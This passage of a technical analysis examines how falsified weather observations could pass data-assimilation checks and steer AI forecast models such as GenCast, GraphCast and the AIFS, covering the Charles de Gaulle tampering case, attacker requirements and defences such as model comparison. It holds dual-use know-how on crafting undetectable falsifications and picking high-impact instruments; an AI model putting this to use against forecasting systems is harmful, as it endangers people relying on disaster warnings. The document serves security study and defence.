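new residuals = y + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = y − Hx̂

The attack makes the estimate wrong by c but leaves the residuals unchanged. No test based on the residuals can detect the attack, because the false readings are the ones the meters would have given if the state had really changed by c.

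The attacker needs to know H and to control every meter whose reading would change if the state changed by c. If m meters measure a state with n unknown values, controlling any m − n + 1 of them is always enough, because the other n − 1 readings cannot determine n unknowns. Some change of state therefore leaves all of those readings the same, and the attacker can use that change as c.

### The background as an independent comparison

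The result does not apply directly to weather forecasting, because the analysis also uses the background, which acts mathematically as an extra set of measurements, one for every grid value. To leave all the residuals unchanged, the attacker would have to change the background by c as well as the observations by Hc. An attacker who controls only observations cannot do this, at least not in the first analysis they attack.

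Suppose the background and a single thermometer have equal typical errors, and the attacker raises the reading by 2 °C. The analysis rises by 1 °C, so the reading is 1 °C further from the analysis than before, and the innovation grows by 2 °C. Without the background, the estimate would match the reading and leave no residual.

In principle, forecasters can therefore see every falsification in the innovations. But they must also distinguish it from an ordinary background error, which is harder when the attacker coordinates the false readings. For example, an attacker might raise the readings by 1 °C at some of the 100 stations in a region small enough that the background error is the same at all of them. As in the earlier example, the errors are 1.2 °C for each station and 0.9 °C for the background.

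| Stations falsified | Rise in the analysis | Gap between falsified and genuine stations, relative to its natural spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 °C | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.10 °C | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.49 °C | 4.2 |
| 90 | 0.88 °C | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.98 °C | No genuine stations left |

If all 100 readings are 1 °C too high, the average innovation rises by 1 °C. Its natural spread is about 0.9 °C, almost all from the shared background error, so the increase looks like a morning when the background is somewhat too cold. The assimilation is designed to correct that kind of error, and it moves the analysis by nearly 1 °C.

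Falsification is easier to notice when some stations are genuine, because comparing one group of stations with another cancels the background error. With half the stations falsified, a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about once in 30,000 comparisons. But a forecaster would have to know which stations to compare. The forecaster could group them by operator or data provider, since an attacker who has reached one provider's systems would probably alter stations in one such group. Trying every possible grouping would be impractical, and some groups would differ strongly by chance.

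The rows for 10 and 90 stations have the same gap. The comparison shows that two groups disagree, but not which one is wrong.

Other instruments may help to decide whether a change is real. If the air near the ground were really 1 °C warmer, aircraft landing in the region, weather balloons and some satellite channels should register it too. To be completely consistent, an attacker would have to alter all of these in the right proportions. Many forecasting centres also use the same observations, and Dahoui and colleagues describe how the centres compare their statistics to separate local processing problems from faults that affect everyone. If an altered satellite feed looks odd at one centre, it should look odd at the others that use it.

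A recent change at ECMWF makes the comparison with the background somewhat less independent of the observations. The centre corrects the analysis in several rounds, and since May 2026 it has repeated the screening in every round except the last so that it can include late observations. The later screenings compare observations with the most recently corrected state instead of the original background. If false observations have already moved that state, they will look less unusual in the next round, and genuine observations that contradict them will look more unusual. If all 100 stations were falsified, one full correction would shrink the average gap caused by the attacker from 1 °C to about 0.02 °C. Monitoring based on the original background would still show the full 1 °C gap.

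### How many corrupted instruments an estimate can tolerate

In control theory, *secure state estimation* is the problem of recovering a system's true state when an unknown set of its sensors gives false readings. When there is no measurement noise and an attacker can set at most s sensors to any values, recovery is always possible if and only if the remaining sensors would still determine the state no matter which 2s sensors were removed.

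To see why, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves a change c that none of the others registers. Split the set in half, and let the first half give the readings for state x + c while all other sensors give the readings for x. Either the true state is x and the first half is false, or the true state is x + c and the second half is false. The readings are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which state is true. Conversely, suppose the state can be determined after removing any 2s sensors. If two states each fitted the readings with at most s false sensors, then at least all but 2s of the sensors would be right for both states, so the two states would have to be the same.

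When all the instruments measure the same quantity, the condition requires that fewer than half of them be corrupted, so at most two out of five thermometers.

The global atmosphere does not meet the condition even when s is zero, because 30 million observations cannot determine 100 million values. Adding the background makes it possible to solve for the state, but only to within the background's errors. The result therefore guarantees nothing for the analysis as a whole. It is more useful locally, where many independent instruments provide information about the same quantity. An attacker might need to corrupt a large share of those instruments over western Europe, but corrupting one is enough to falsify the pressure analysis near an isolated ocean buoy.

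Noise weakens the guarantee further, because no method can rule out a falsification smaller than the ordinary errors. The result also assumes that H is known exactly, and finding the false sensors may require searching an enormous number of combinations.

Ordinary data assimilation does not reach even this theoretical limit. If three thermometers correctly read 10 °C and two falsified ones read 20 °C, the median is 10 °C but the average is 14 °C. Assimilation behaves like the average unless it down-weights outliers. Down-weighting usually brings the result closer to the median, but only when the false values are far enough away to count as outliers.

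### Bias correction

Many instruments have steady errors, so ECMWF estimates and subtracts them as part of the assimilation. It divides the observations into groups, such as one channel of one satellite instrument, and gives each group a correction of the form

b = β₀ + β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + …

where the p values describe conditions such as the scan position or the height of the sun. The assimilation adjusts the coefficients β to fit the new data, starting from the estimates of the previous analysis. A *stiffness parameter*, M, sets how firmly it holds on to those earlier estimates. They count as much as M new observations.

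If an attacker adds a constant offset to a group that supplies N observations per window, and other instruments keep the analysis close to the truth, roughly M/(M + N) of the offset remains uncorrected after one window. For a station with 12 reports per window and an M of 60, 83 per cent remains after one window, 48 per cent after two days and 8 per cent after a week. For a satellite channel with 100,000 observations per window and an M of 10,000, only 9 per cent remains after one window. These values of M and N are illustrative, but large groups of satellite data generally allow fast correction.

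A forecasting system that corrects for station bias tends to cancel out a steady falsification, but the falsification can still do harm when it stops. If the system has learned to subtract 1 °C from a station's readings and they become genuine again, it will at first keep subtracting 1 °C and make them too cold.

Bias correction can also help the attacker if too few genuine instruments measure the same quantity. The analysis then follows the false data, and the system may treat the genuine instruments as biased. It would then adjust their readings towards the false data, removing the disagreement that might have exposed the falsification.

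None of this offers much protection against the attacks computed for GenCast. A group typically has one to ten coefficients. These can describe an offset or a dependence on scan angle, but not an intricate pattern that the attacker recalculates for each day's weather.

### The Charles de Gaulle case

The best-known suspected case of tampering with weather observations was aimed at gamblers rather than forecasters. DL News reported that the temperature recorded at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport rose sharply and soon fell again on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026. Users of Polymarket, a website for betting on real-world events, had bet on the day's highest temperature in Paris, as measured at the station. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one user won $21,398 on 15 April by betting on a maximum of 22 °C, and that meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause.

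WMOT (2026) credits weather enthusiasts online with noticing the anomaly. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim) reports that a French weather association suspected a betting scam. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the sensor data and inspected the station before the service filed a complaint with the airport police.

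The true temperature was around 18 °C, so the reading was about 4 °C too high. That is 2.7 times the expected spread of 1.5 °C from the earlier example. ECMWF's check for surface stations would not have flagged an error of that size, so a forecasting centre could have accepted the reading even though amateurs found it absurd.

The case also doesn't prove that forecasts are easy to corrupt. If ten equally good stations had been measuring the same air, the false reading would have raised the analysis by only about 0.3 °C. It might not have reached the analysis at all, because assimilation uses reports from particular times and can miss a brief spike that a daily maximum would record. The bet depended on a single instrument, whose reading was not combined with a background forecast or with readings from neighbouring stations.

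In *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, a July 2026 opinion piece in *MIT Technology Review*, Kuglitsch, Dramsch (who works on the AIFS at ECMWF) and colleagues used the case to warn of more serious tampering. They argue that current methods can usually catch tampering with a single station but struggle if someone remotely alters many stations at once and keeps each change small enough to look plausible. Careful checks can take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on time. They imagine traders who distort forecasts of renewable power to move electricity prices, and a hostile state that triggers a disaster warning or blocks one.

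They offer no experiment, but the example with 100 stations supports the central point. A 1 °C change at every station would pass each individual check and shift the analysis by almost 1 °C. Altering only ten of the stations shifts it by just 0.1 °C, so an attacker would need to control most of a region's stations, perhaps through a system that collects their data. Other kinds of instrument could still contradict the false readings. Even if they didn't, the attack would directly affect mostly conditions near the ground in one region, whereas the attack on GenCast changed every variable at every height across the globe.

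Kuglitsch, Dramsch and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of the stations, human oversight, and better communication between station operators, national weather services and forecasting centres. These measures would help when two groups of stations disagree and statistical tests of the readings cannot show which group is false. An operator can compare the transmitted values with those stored at the station, or send someone to look at the instrument, as Météo-France did.

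## What the attacker must know and how long the attack must last

Besides passing the quality checks, the attacker must know which false data would do the most damage. That depends on K_Sᵀg, the influence of each altered observation on the forecast. To calculate it, the attacker needs the AI model's weights, the state from which the forecast will start, and the gain. The published attacks assume the attacker knows the weights and the state, and they don't need the gain because they change the grid values directly.

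### The model's weights

The weights are the easiest of these to get. Deng and colleagues justify their white-box attack by listing models that anyone can download, including GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, Microsoft's Aurora, and Prithvi-WxC from IBM and NASA. Imgrund and colleagues also list ECMWF's AIFS as open. They acknowledge that developers may keep future models closed, which would make the attack much harder.

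A weather service may also retrain a public model before using it. Retraining does not necessarily remove the weakness, since Froelich and Engelke could also steer cyclones in a retrained GraphCast. But they attacked the retrained version directly, and an attacker who has only the public version may do worse.

The November paper by Vonich and Hakim gives some idea of how much less effective an optimised starting state becomes when the model's weights change. They optimised GraphCast's starting state together with a correction to its weights, with about 0.5 per cent as many parameters as the model. When they penalised both kinds of change about equally, the error over ten days fell by about 80 per cent. The same starting states reduced it by only 29 per cent in the uncorrected GraphCast. Ordinary retraining would probably weaken an attack less than this, because the optimisation here fitted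 the weights and the starting state to each other separately for each date.

### The starting state

The attacker has to falsify observations before the analysis exists, but Imgrund and colleagues say the attacker can forecast the analysis. Someone who has the two states before the ones GenCast will take as input could run the model 12 and 24 hours ahead and calculate the perturbation from those forecasts.

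The error in this forecast would be much larger than the perturbation. The background error in these experiments is the error of a 12-hour GenCast forecast, so the attacker's estimate of even the earlier state would be wrong by about one background error. On the wide reading of the budget, the perturbation is at most 7 per cent of that error.

The attack could still work if the gradient g is about the same in the predicted state as in the real one. If the model is sensitive to a broad band of moist air, a small error in the band's position probably makes little difference. But for the earlier example network, which calculates x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the slope can fall from 11 to −9 when x changes by 0.003. An attacker who knew x only to within 0.01 could not tell whether to increase or decrease it.

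An attacker could search for a perturbation that works for many possible starting states, much as the attack on GenCast accounts for the random noise in the model's forecasts. However, the experiments started from the actual ERA5 states, and Imgrund and colleagues report no results for perturbations calculated from a forecast. Testing these would be easy because it requires no assimilation system.

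Longer forecasts also require finer adjustments, so in their earlier paper Vonich and Hakim had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic to optimise forecasts beyond 14 days. An attacker with an imprecise estimate of the state could not make such fine adjustments, so attacks through observations are probably limited to shorter forecasts.

### The assimilation system

The gain is harder to find out than the weights because it changes with every analysis. But an attacker who could predict which observations the centre will use, and how uncertain the background will be, could estimate the gain in advance without knowing what the other instruments will measure. Satellite orbits are predictable, but it is harder to predict which data will arrive late and how cloud will affect the screening.

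A rough estimate of how each observation affects the forecast might be enough if it gets the signs right. Suppose every altered observation influences the forecast equally, and the attacker changes a share p of them in the direction that strengthens the false storm and the rest in the wrong direction. The attack then keeps a share 2p − 1 of its full effect, which is 80 per cent if the attacker is right about nine observations in ten, 20 per cent if they are right about six in ten, and nothing if they are guessing.

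A government whose own weather service runs an assimilation system would have a large advantage, because forecasting centres share many of their observations. It could calculate the gain of its own system and hope the target's is similar. Imgrund and colleagues likewise think the attack may be beyond ordinary cybercriminals but would suit a state. Mahendran and colleagues expect attacks on AI weather models to need "substantial expertise and sustained effort".

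### Trial and error

In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no access to the model's weights and learns from its responses to altered inputs. Imgrund and colleagues consider this impractical for weather models. Such attacks need at least 1,000 attempts, and usually many more. With one forecast every 12 hours, 1,000 attempts would take 500 days, or 250 days against a model that runs every six hours, like the AIFS.

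The attack is harder than this count suggests, because the attacker never sees the forecast that the genuine data would have produced. Suppose a trial falsification changes the forecast temperature by 0.1 °C, and the attacker can predict the untampered forecast to within 1 °C. The attacker would need 100 trials, or 50 days at two forecasts a day, to reduce the uncertainty to the size of the effect, and this would test only one pattern of falsification. The weather would change in the meantime, and every trial would give the forecasting centre another chance to notice the false data.

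Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a black-box attacker would need a single perturbation that works on many days. The starting states that Vonich and Hakim optimised for GraphCast suggest that this would be difficult. The average of their changes brought almost no benefit, and the changes for temperature, wind and geopotential lost most of their resemblance to earlier ones within 1 to 1.5 days. But Vonich and Hakim optimised each date separately, and a perturbation designed to work on many days might do better.

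### Substitute models

The more practical option is to attack a substitute model and hope that the same perturbation works on the real one. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) does this to fool software that detects tropical cyclones in forecasts, because estimating gradients from repeated queries would take too much computing power. If the weather model is closed, the attacker could use a public model as the substitute or train one to imitate the published forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues expect imitation to be slow because the attacker cannot choose the inputs. The imitation may also fail to match the real model's gradients, since gradients differed greatly even between the accurate networks that Chen and colleagues tested.

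There is some direct evidence that attacks transfer between weather models. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* used the method of Imgrund and colleagues to remove 219 cases of extreme rain from GenCast's forecasts, then applied the same perturbations to GraphCast. The attack could change only temperature and wind, in a single atmospheric state 12 hours before the rain. Its budget was 0.07 in normalised units, following the original implementation. If one unit is one background error, this matches the wide reading's maximum of 0.071.

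In GenCast, the attack reduced rain in the target area by 95 per cent and brought every grid point with extreme rain below the threshold. In GraphCast, the figures were 48 and 81 per cent. The paper treats this as limited transfer because its own method, which steers GenCast's noise-removal process, did somewhat better in GraphCast. But for a weather service, an attack that removes about half the rain from a model it was not designed for would still be serious. Disturbance outside the target area also fell by almost 90 per cent, which could make the transferred attack less conspicuous.

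GenCast and GraphCast may be an unusually favourable pair for an attacker, since both come from Google DeepMind and were trained on ERA5. The test also covers only 12 hours, while the original attack worked two days ahead. The beneficial changes computed for GraphCast transferred less well to Pangu-Weather over several days, and Vonich and Hakim warn that continuing to optimise for GraphCast can eventually make Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. An attacker who optimises too much against a substitute might therefore weaken the attack on the real model.

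### Keeping a forecast wrong

The effect of a successful attack on one forecast may not last long enough to matter, because new forecasts appear every 6 or 12 hours and genuine observations may correct the error before anyone acts on it. A trader who buys electricity for the next day could still lose money on a single false forecast, but to hide a hurricane until it is too late to evacuate, the attacker would have to corrupt one forecast after another.

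Imgrund and colleagues, who do not test a sustained attack, suggest that persistence could also help the attacker. The background carries part of each error into the next analysis, so small falsifications could add up. Suppose that each falsification changes the analysis by d and a fraction f of any existing error survives to the next analysis. After n analyses, the total is

d(1 + f + f² + … + fⁿ⁻¹) = d(1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f)

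If f is less than 1, this approaches d/(1 − f). The changes add up fully only if each new one matches what remains of the earlier ones, which the wind has meanwhile moved and distorted. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their typical total approaches d/√(1 − f²). With d = 0.1 °C, the results are:

| Fraction that survives (f) | Matching changes, after four analyses | Matching changes, limit | Unrelated changes, limit |
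|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 °C | 0.14 °C | 0.10 °C |
| 0.5 | 0.19 °C | 0.20 °C | 0.12 °C |
| 0.8 | 0.30 °C | 0.50 °C | 0.17 °C |
| 0.9 | 0.34 °C | 1.00 °C | 0.23 °C |

The value of f depends on how fast errors grow between analyses and how much of them the observations remove. If an error grows by a factor a and all observations together have a weight of W, then

f = a(1 − W)

An error that doubles once a day grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 12 hours. If the observations have half the weight (W = 0.5), f is about 0.7, and persistence can more than triple the effect of a falsification. With ten equally good instruments, W is about 0.91 and f about 0.13, so persistence adds only about 15 per cent. Small falsifications can therefore build up over a poorly observed ocean, but hardly at all where genuine observations are plentiful.

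If W is below about 0.3, f exceeds 1 and the error keeps growing even if the attacker stops falsifying data. But ordinary errors would grow the same way, so a good assimilation system would estimate a large background error there and give new observations more weight.

A long attack also has drawbacks for the attacker. Each later forecast of the same event covers a shorter period, which leaves less time for a small change to grow. The shorter period may not protect GenCast, since the attack on extreme rain worked at a lead time of only 12 hours. A long attack also adds more false data to the forecasting centre's monitoring statistics, which makes a steady offset easier to detect. If the innovations are independent, the offset is twice as large, measured in standard errors, after four analyses as after one.

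### Comparing forecasts

Weather services often run an *ensemble*, a set of slightly different forecasts, to see how uncertain the weather is. An ensemble gives little protection if every forecast starts from the same tampered analysis. The published results for GenCast are medians of five forecasts, so the attack shifts the ensemble's median and not just a single forecast.

Adding random noise to the starting states does not solve the problem either. If the attack changes the analysis by δ and member i of the ensemble starts with an extra random error eᵢ, its forecast changes by about gᵀδ + gᵀeᵢ. The random part averages out across the members, leaving the attack's contribution, gᵀδ. *Forecasting Fails* notes that the average of FourCastNet's forecasts from randomly perturbed states stays close to the unperturbed forecast. The average around a tampered state would likewise probably stay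 close to the tampered forecast, and the ensemble members could agree on a storm that does not exist. Lizerbram and colleagues similarly caution that FourCastNetv2 may predict consistent global patterns from imperfect starting states but misrepresent the intensity and duration of extreme weather.

Noise could help against an attack that relies on a very fine quirk, but it would do little against one that uses a broad pattern. In the sine example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to x and averaging the results reduces the quirk's contribution to the slope from as much as 10 to about 0.1.

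Other models provide a better comparison, but what they can reveal depends on what they share with the attacked forecast.

| Comparison forecast | What it shares with the attacked forecast | When it would probably disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same AI model | Weights and analysis | If added noise disrupts a very fine quirk |
| A different AI model | Analysis and often training data | If the attack exploits a quirk of one model |
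| A physics-based model | Analysis | If the attack exploits a quirk of AI models |
| The same AI model, started from another centre's analysis | Weights and many observations | If the false data affect the two analyses differently |

Trying to fool several AI models at once would probably weaken an attack. When Vonich and Hakim accepted only changes that improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, just 17 per cent of the proposed changes qualified in the first stage of the optimisation. The restriction also more than halved the improvement in GraphCast's forecasts.

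Imgrund and colleagues object that a hidden storm would never trigger a check against a physics-based model. This objection holds for a service that runs such a model only on demand, and a company that has only an AI model could not make the check at all. Where both models run routinely, as at ECMWF, the storm would still appear in the physics-based forecast unless the attack also worked on that model.

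Routine comparison would produce false alarms, however. Suppose a service compares wind, temperature and rain in 1,000 cities twice a day, and raises an alarm when a difference is large enough to occur only once in 10,000 comparisons without an attack. It would get about four false alarms a week. Forecasters could investigate that many, but the models probably disagree most often in unusual weather, when forecasters are busiest.

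Starting the same AI model from another centre's analysis would help to settle such a disagreement. *The Compatibility between the Pangu Weather Forecasting Model and Meteorological Operational Data* (2023) ran Pangu-Weather from the analyses of several forecasting systems, which shows that this is feasible. Forecast quality depended on the analysis, so some disagreement is normal. But if a hurricane disappeared only when the model started from one centre's analysis, forecasters would have good reason to examine the observations behind that analysis. Falsified data from a satellite might reach both centres, but a perturbation tailored to one centre's gain would probably be much less coordinated at the other.

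Forecasters might also notice that the weather looks wrong. In some GenCast forecasts in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, the rain almost vanished from the target area without increasing nearby, which the paper describes as physically unrealistic. The attack also disturbed extreme rain elsewhere in the world. The attacked forecasts scored between 0.47 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 means the areas of extreme rain outside the target match those in the untampered forecast. Someone who saw only the attacked forecast might miss these changes, but comparing it with another model's forecast could expose them even if nobody was looking at the target area.

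A storm should become harder to hide as it approaches, because forecasters can see it in radar and satellite images that do not depend on the AI model. They have no such direct evidence against a false forecast that a storm will form in two days.

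## Whether a few high-impact observations are enough

The average observation has little influence on the analysis, but an attacker can choose to falsify one that has more. The forecast of a particular storm can depend on conditions several days earlier over a small part of the ocean, where there may be only a few instruments. If the attacker controls one of them, the millions of observations elsewhere offer little protection.

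To investigate why its global forecasts were occasionally very poor, the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) fed its assimilation system imitation balloon soundings taken from ECMWF's analysis. This eliminated more than 90 per cent of the failures, according to Carlis, Alpert and colleagues (2010) in *Update on the NCEP GFS Forecast Skill Score Dropouts*. The result suggests that most of the failures came from errors in the starting state rather than in the forecast model. But it doesn't show that a few observations were to blame, because the soundings carried information from an analysis based on millions of observations.

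### One buoy against a hundred stations

For a single observation, the formula gᵀK_S d from earlier becomes

change in forecast = gradient × gain × change in observation

where the gradient is the effect of the analysis on the forecast. A *high-impact observation* is one that changes a particular forecast far more than the average observation does. It usually has a large gain, because there are few other observations nearby, and lies where the gradient is steep.

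Suppose a lone buoy floats near a young storm, and raising the analysed pressure there by 1 hPa raises the storm's forecast central pressure by 2 hPa. On land, 100 stations measure pressure in another area, where a 1 hPa change in the analysis changes the same forecast by only 0.5 hPa. The readings and the background all have a typical error of 1 hPa. The table shows what happens if the attacker raises readings by 2 hPa.

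| Falsified instruments | Gradient | Gain | Change in the storm's forecast pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lone buoy | 2 | 0.50 | 2.0 hPa |
| One of the 100 stations | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 hPa |
| All 100 stations | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.0 hPa |
| The buoy, if nine genuine buoys were next to it | 2 | 0.09 | 0.4 hPa |

The buoy has about 200 times the effect of one station and twice the effect of all 100 stations together. Most of this difference comes from the buoy's isolation.

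Down-weighting limits this effect. With the Huber norm and the earlier settings, the lone buoy can move the analysis by at most 2 hPa, and therefore the forecast by at most 4 hPa. Reaching these limits requires falsifying the buoy's reading by 4 hPa.

### Measuring the impact of real observations

Weather services routinely estimate how much each observation improved or worsened a forecast. They compare the error of a forecast that starts from the analysis with the error of one that starts from the background, then divide the difference among the observations. If e is the squared forecast error, and g_a and g_b are its gradients for the two starting states, then

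impact of observation i = innovation i × entry i of Kᵀ(g_a + g_b)/2

The formula averages two gradients because the slope of a squared error changes as the error shrinks. Suppose the forecast from the background is 3 °C too warm and the forecast from the analysis is 2 °C too warm, so the squared error falls from 9 to 4. If one observation cooled the forecast by 1.5 °C and another warmed it by 0.5 °C, their impacts are −1.5 × (3 + 2) = −7.5 and 0.5 × (3 + 2) = +2.5. These add up to −5, the actual change in squared error.

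The second observation made the forecast worse, but it may have been accurate. It may have corrected a local error in the background that had been offsetting an error elsewhere.

The gradients can come from an adjoint or from an ensemble of forecasts. In *Ensemble-based observation impact estimates using the NCEP GFS*, Ota, Derber and colleagues (2013) applied the ensemble method to 24-hour forecasts at NCEP. Hu and colleagues favour this method for models that resolve individual thunderstorms, which often have no adjoint and in which errors grow very nonlinearly.

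These estimates are only a rough guide to what an attacker could do. They multiply the forecast's sensitivity to an observation by the actual difference between that observation and the background, whereas an attacker chooses how to change the observation. An observation that matched the background has no impact on that day's forecast, but falsifying it could have a large one.

### Loss, random error and steering

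Losing a satellite's data, adding random errors to them and altering them to produce a chosen forecast can all do harm, but to different degrees. Suppose a temperature forecast depends equally on 100 separate areas. In each area, seven equally good satellites measure the same quantity, and their errors are independent and as large as the background error. Changing the analysis in one area by one typical error changes the forecast by 0.1 °C.

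| What happens to one satellite's data | Typical change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| The data are missing | 0.13 °C |
| Each value has an extra random error of typical size | 0.13 °C |
| Each value is wrong by one typical error, in the direction that warms the forecast | 1.25 °C |

Ordinary errors in this analysis would change the forecast by about 0.35 °C. Losing the satellite or making it noisier therefore matters little, while steering has more than three times the effect of ordinary errors. Steering does more because its effects add up across the 100 areas, while those of loss and noise mostly cancel. If the attacker got the direction right in only six areas out of ten, steering would still change the forecast by 0.25 °C.

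Withdrawal experiments, in which a forecasting centre leaves out some observations and reruns its forecasts, measure the first of these effects. An attacker who controlled the same observations could change the forecast at least as much, because they could stop sending them. They could also produce the same analysis without an obvious outage by sending the values that an analysis made without those observations would predict, since observations that already fit the minimum of J perfectly do not move it. But an experiment that shows little harm does not limit what an attacker could do, because a satellite whose loss would hardly matter could still be used to steer the forecast.

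### Hurricane Sandy without polar-orbiting satellites

An experiment that withheld satellite data from forecasts of Hurricane Sandy gives the most vivid evidence that a small change in the analysis can determine the forecast of a disaster. In October 2012, Sandy moved north over the Atlantic, then turned sharply west into New Jersey. ECMWF's forecasts consistently predicted the place and time of landfall from five days ahead. In *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy*, McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut (2013) reran the system without data from polar-orbiting satellites, which supplied about 90 per cent of its observations. They withheld the data from 20 October and started the key forecast on 25 October.

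Leaving out these data for five days changed the analysed surface pressure by only 1 to 2 hPa in the places that mattered to the forecast. The analysis showed a slightly weaker storm and a slightly weaker depression in the North Pacific, where the difference covered a much wider area. For three days, the forecast hardly differed from the one made with all the data. By the fifth day, it placed Sandy well offshore, heading for landfall in Maine, some 800 km too far north. The researchers traced the failure to the North Pacific depression, which had altered the large-scale flow that steered the storm.

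A false report from a lone buoy can shift the analysed pressure near it by up to 1 or 2 hPa. However, the change in the North Pacific covered a wide area and came with changes in wind and temperature that had developed over five days. A single buoy could produce only one pattern of changes, which would probably cover a smaller area and might not affect the same part of the flow.

The researchers also withheld smaller sets of data. The forecast still predicted the landfall without geostationary satellites, with a slight error in timing. It was also correct without any microwave or infrared radiation measurements, without satellite measurements of wind over the sea, and without radio occultation data (which come from the bending of navigation signals in the atmosphere). Removing the radiation measurements changed the analysis almost as much as removing all the polar-orbiting satellites, but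 the forecast was still correct, so the size of a change in the analysis is a poor guide to how much it harms the forecast.

The failure was partly due to the assimilation giving the remaining observations too little weight. The experiment first used background errors estimated for the full observing system. McNally and colleagues then recalculated these errors for the depleted system and found they were about 50 per cent larger on average, which gave the remaining observations more weight. With this change, the five-day forecast was almost as good as the original forecast, although the four-day forecast improved only slightly. The same adjustment may not help against falsification, because a centre that believes it has a full set of good observations has no reason to increase its estimate of the background error.

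The experiment also shows that a storm might be difficult to hide. Even without the polar-orbiting satellites, the forecast was right from three days before landfall. ECMWF's *Evaluation of forecasts for hurricane Sandy* reports that some members of an ensemble run without these satellites still correctly predicted the landfall, so forecasters would have had some warning.

### Observations that made a forecast worse

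Hotta, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Proactive QC* that removing a few harmful observations can improve a forecast considerably. Using a lower-resolution version of NCEP's global system, they looked for regions where the six-hour forecast was unusually poor, estimated which observations had made it worse, and repeated the analysis without them. From more than 200 candidates, they chose the 20 cases with the largest estimated improvement.

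One of these was a forecast for the Arctic north of Siberia that started on 6 February. The estimates pointed mainly to winds derived from images taken by MODIS, an instrument on two polar-orbiting satellites, and to a lesser extent to balloon and marine reports. The researchers tried several rules for rejecting these types of data.

| Observations rejected in the region | Number | Share of all observations | Effect on the 24-hour forecast |
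|---|---|---|---|
| All of the suspect types | 5,915 | 0.34% | Better in some places, worse in others |
| Only those with a harmful estimated impact | 3,326 | 0.19% | Error up to 48% lower locally, with little harm elsewhere |
| Only those with an especially harmful impact | 616 | 0.04% | Smaller improvement |

The error measure uses the squared errors in variables such as wind and temperature, so a 48 per cent reduction means typical errors fell by about 28 per cent. Ota and colleagues had already improved the same regional forecast by about 30 per cent by rejecting harmful MODIS winds.

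The first two rows show why steering is more powerful than loss. Rejecting whole types of data had mixed effects, while choosing observations by the sign of their impact mostly changed the forecast in the desired direction, with slightly more than half as many rejections. Hotta and colleagues chose using an analysis from six hours later, which showed how the forecast had gone wrong. An attacker would want to choose the same way but wouldn't have that analysis.

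It is also uncertain whether the MODIS winds were faulty, since Hotta and colleagues suggest either that the winds had unusual errors or that the assimilation handled them badly. Even in a system that works well, about half of all observations make a forecast worse. After the researchers removed the harmful MODIS winds, the remaining ones became the most beneficial type of data in the region. The choice of cases may also exaggerate the benefit, because almost any change to the starting state of an exceptionally bad forecast is likely to improve the forecast. The method failed in two of the 20 cases, and it reduced the average error over the middle and high latitudes of a hemisphere by at most about 2 per cent.

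Clear faults may do less harm because forecasting centres remove the data. ECMWF blocked AIRS, an infrared sounder, from 23 June to 10 July 2025 because one channel had become noisier. The centre used that channel to detect clouds, so the noise could have affected decisions about the instrument's other channels too. An attacker who falsified such a channel could also affect how the others are used, but the centre might respond by blocking the whole instrument.

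### Sending instruments to sensitive places

Meteorologists sometimes add observations where they expect them to matter most. They calculate where a forecast is most sensitive to its starting state, then send an aircraft there to drop instruments that measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as they fall. For flights into atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of very moist air, both adjoint and ensemble calculations have usually shown the greatest sensitivity in the core and at the edges of the band.

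In *The DOTSTAR Observations in Improving Tropical Cyclones Forecast using Ensemble-based Data Assimilation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied this kind of targeting for Typhoon Morakot, which brought record rain to Taiwan in 2009. Using an ensemble of 50 high-resolution forecasts, they predicted that observations in the storm's south-western quadrant would matter most. An attacker with a similar forecasting system could presumably do the same.

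Such campaigns support the idea that a few well-placed observations can matter, but they add observations, the opposite of a withdrawal experiment, and don't test whether an attacker could steer the analysis. Genuine observations help by bringing the analysis closer to the truth, whatever that turns out to be. An attacker has to move it in a particular direction, and so needs to know the sign of each observation's influence as well as where that influence is large.

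Routine instruments can also have a high impact. In a talk, Lindskog, Lavers and colleagues (2026) reported that drifting buoys were important for reducing ECMWF's forecast errors between August 2025 and March 2026. This fits with the older studies, in which buoys had a high influence on the analysis.

### Observation impact in AI forecasts

An AI model might be more vulnerable than a physics-based one to the same change in the observations. Bormann, Pinnington and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A comparison of observing system experiments*. They withheld four kinds of data in turn over two three-month periods in 2022 and 2023, and started ECMWF's AI and physics-based models from the same analyses made without those data.

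The AIFS usually lost more accuracy than the physics-based model when observations were withheld. In the tropics, withholding conventional, microwave or infrared observations increased the error of its five-day forecasts of high-level winds by at least twice the percentage seen in the physics-based model. But outside the tropics, even the most damaging omissions only made a five-day AIFS forecast about as accurate as one for five and a quarter days normally is. The AIFS is half a day to a day and a half ahead of the physics-based model at that range, so it remained more accurate.

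Bormann and colleagues suggest two reasons for the larger losses. The AIFS adds less error of its own, so errors in the starting state make up more of the total. It also depends on analyses that resemble those it trained on. When ECMWF tested its May 2026 upgrade, the AIFS at first made worse forecasts from the new analyses, even though they were more accurate, and ECMWF had to retrain it slightly.

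The second reason matters more for security. Removing conventional data shifted the average analysis by up to 2 hPa at high latitudes and by more than 0.4 °C in parts of the tropics. Assimilation produced these broad shifts, so they clearly survive it. If the AIFS responds badly to them for reasons unrelated to the atmosphere, an attacker might have a practical way to make it less accurate. Making it predict a chosen storm would be much harder, and withholding data can't show whether that is possible.

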